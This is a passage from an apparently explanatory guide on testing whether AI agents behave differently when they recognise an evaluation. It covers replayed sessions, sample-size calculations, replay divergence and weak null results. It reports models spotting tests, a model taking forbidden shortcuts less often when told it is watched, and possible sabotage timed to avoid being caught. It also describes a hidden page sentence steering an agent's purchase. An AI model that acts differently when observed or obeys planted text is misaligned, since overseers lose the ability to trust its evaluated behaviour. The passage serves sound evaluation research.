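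Järviniemi and colleagues measured effects as changes in the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, so changes in rare behaviour still show up on this scale.

They also warn against adjusting a scenario until a model misbehaves, then removing one feature and crediting its removal with the improvement. The rate of misbehaviour would probably fall anyway, because the adjustments stopped at a version where chance helped produce it. To reduce this problem, they tried their adjustments on random combinations of features and models.

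### Real tasks replayed in a sandbox

Researchers can also keep the task and change the environment. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues collected the institute's own sessions with Claude Code, had a model summarise the tasks, and reran them in a simulated environment. They then showed Claude models one real session and one simulated session and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

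When the simulated tasks instead offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, all the models tested identified the simulation more easily. The environment was equally realistic, so the tasks themselves probably revealed the test, and a more realistic environment would not fix that. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may notice flaws they missed.

Re-running an agent requires a response to each new tool call. Williams and colleagues, whose ChatGPT forecasts an earlier section described, also used a model to simulate these responses for about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's staff. The model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model then compared real and simulated sessions. When the simulator had none of these aids, the second model mistook the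 simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an agent goes over budget in 1% of purchases when it recognises a test and in 3% when it doesn't. The usual formula for the number of runs in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

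where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 1% and 3%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765.

The developer would therefore need about 1,530 runs in total and expect about 8 overspends in one condition and 23 in the other. With only 50 runs per condition, an agent that overspends in 3% of runs would have a 22% chance of never overspending.

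Larger effects take far fewer runs to detect. Announcing a test cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of forbidden shortcuts from 34% to 7%, and about 32 runs per condition would be enough to detect a drop of that size. Telling 1% from 2% would take about 2,300 runs per condition.

The formula assumes that every run is independent. If the developer runs one kettle errand 765 times, the result applies to that errand and may not hold for other purchases. In Burnat and Davidson's study, a single task produced 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful answers. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) compares agents with and without a sentence announcing an evaluation, using 10,080 pairs from only 12 cases. It averages the differences within each case before combining them, which is safer than treating every pair as independent.

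### What can spoil a re-run

Even a perfect restoration may not reproduce the agent's behaviour. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted coding agents partway through their tasks. The software repeated 11,702 recorded actions, and 99.99% gave the same success or error code as the original. The models ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from their choices. Yet one small model departed from its original actions in more than 90% of restarts where nothing had changed, and another did so in about half. The two models ran under different set-ups, which probably explains part of the difference between them. An overseer who didn't also re-run the agent with nothing changed could mistake this variation for the effect of a hidden sentence.

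Once the agent acts differently, the rest of the recording may no longer apply. Gonuguntla switched models about a third of the way through each task, and the next action differed in roughly three quarters of the runs. On average, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps were still valid. Changing a page might have a smaller effect than changing the model, but the recording would still lack any page that only the new run opens. The overseer can either compare just the next action, as AttriGuard does, or let the agent continue in a working copy of the shop.

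A rebuilt copy also needs checking. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct a programmer's files from a session log. The software repeats the original tool calls and repairs the copy wherever the results differ from the recorded ones. Simulated users are harder to check. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays coding sessions with a model in the user's place, but the model reacts only when the recording contains relevant evidence. If a new agent made an unfamiliar kind of mistake, the simulated user might not object.

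More runs will not correct a faulty copy. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that averaging reduces random noise but can't generally remove a systematic shift, such as one caused by a missing handling fee.

Some actions are unsafe to repeat, because a second run could place another order or send another email. The bank Nubank replaces tools that take such actions with simulated ones when it tests customer-service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that batches of 100 simulated conversations took less than ten minutes, but that these tests did not cover delays, lasting changes or side effects. For the kettle, the overseer could stop each run just before the order goes through. This would show which kettle the agent chose, but not how it would respond if the payment failed.

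Finally, the agent may be responding to a cue that nobody thought to change. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a test of flattery in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether prompts were phrased as questions or statements. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), telling models that they were in real use did not reliably stop them from identifying the task as a test, because the style of the text still suggested one. Two versions of a task could therefore both look like tests, even if one is presented as coming from a real customer.

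### When the change makes no difference

If the agent still buys the $39 kettle after the overseer removes the hidden sentence, the sentence was probably not necessary for that choice, but it may have been sufficient. If a customer review on the same page also recommends that kettle, removing either text alone might change nothing, while removing both would lead the agent to choose a different one. The overseer could detect this by substituting the whole page that a person received, provided that page contained neither text.

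The number of runs determines how large an effect could go unnoticed. If the agent overspends in about 1% of 765 runs in each condition, the true difference is probably no more than about one percentage point in either direction. With 50 runs in each condition, the difference could be nearly four points.

Rare failures are harder to rule out. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

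A null result is also weak evidence if the agent recognised both versions as tests. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they studied, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage a task only when confident it wouldn't be caught, or wait for some other trigger. Researchers can at least check whether the cue worked by asking the model, in a separate run, which version looks like a test. They can also include a change that should affect the agent, such as raising the user's budget from $40 to $60. If the agent's purchases still stay the same, the experiment may be unable to detect any effect.
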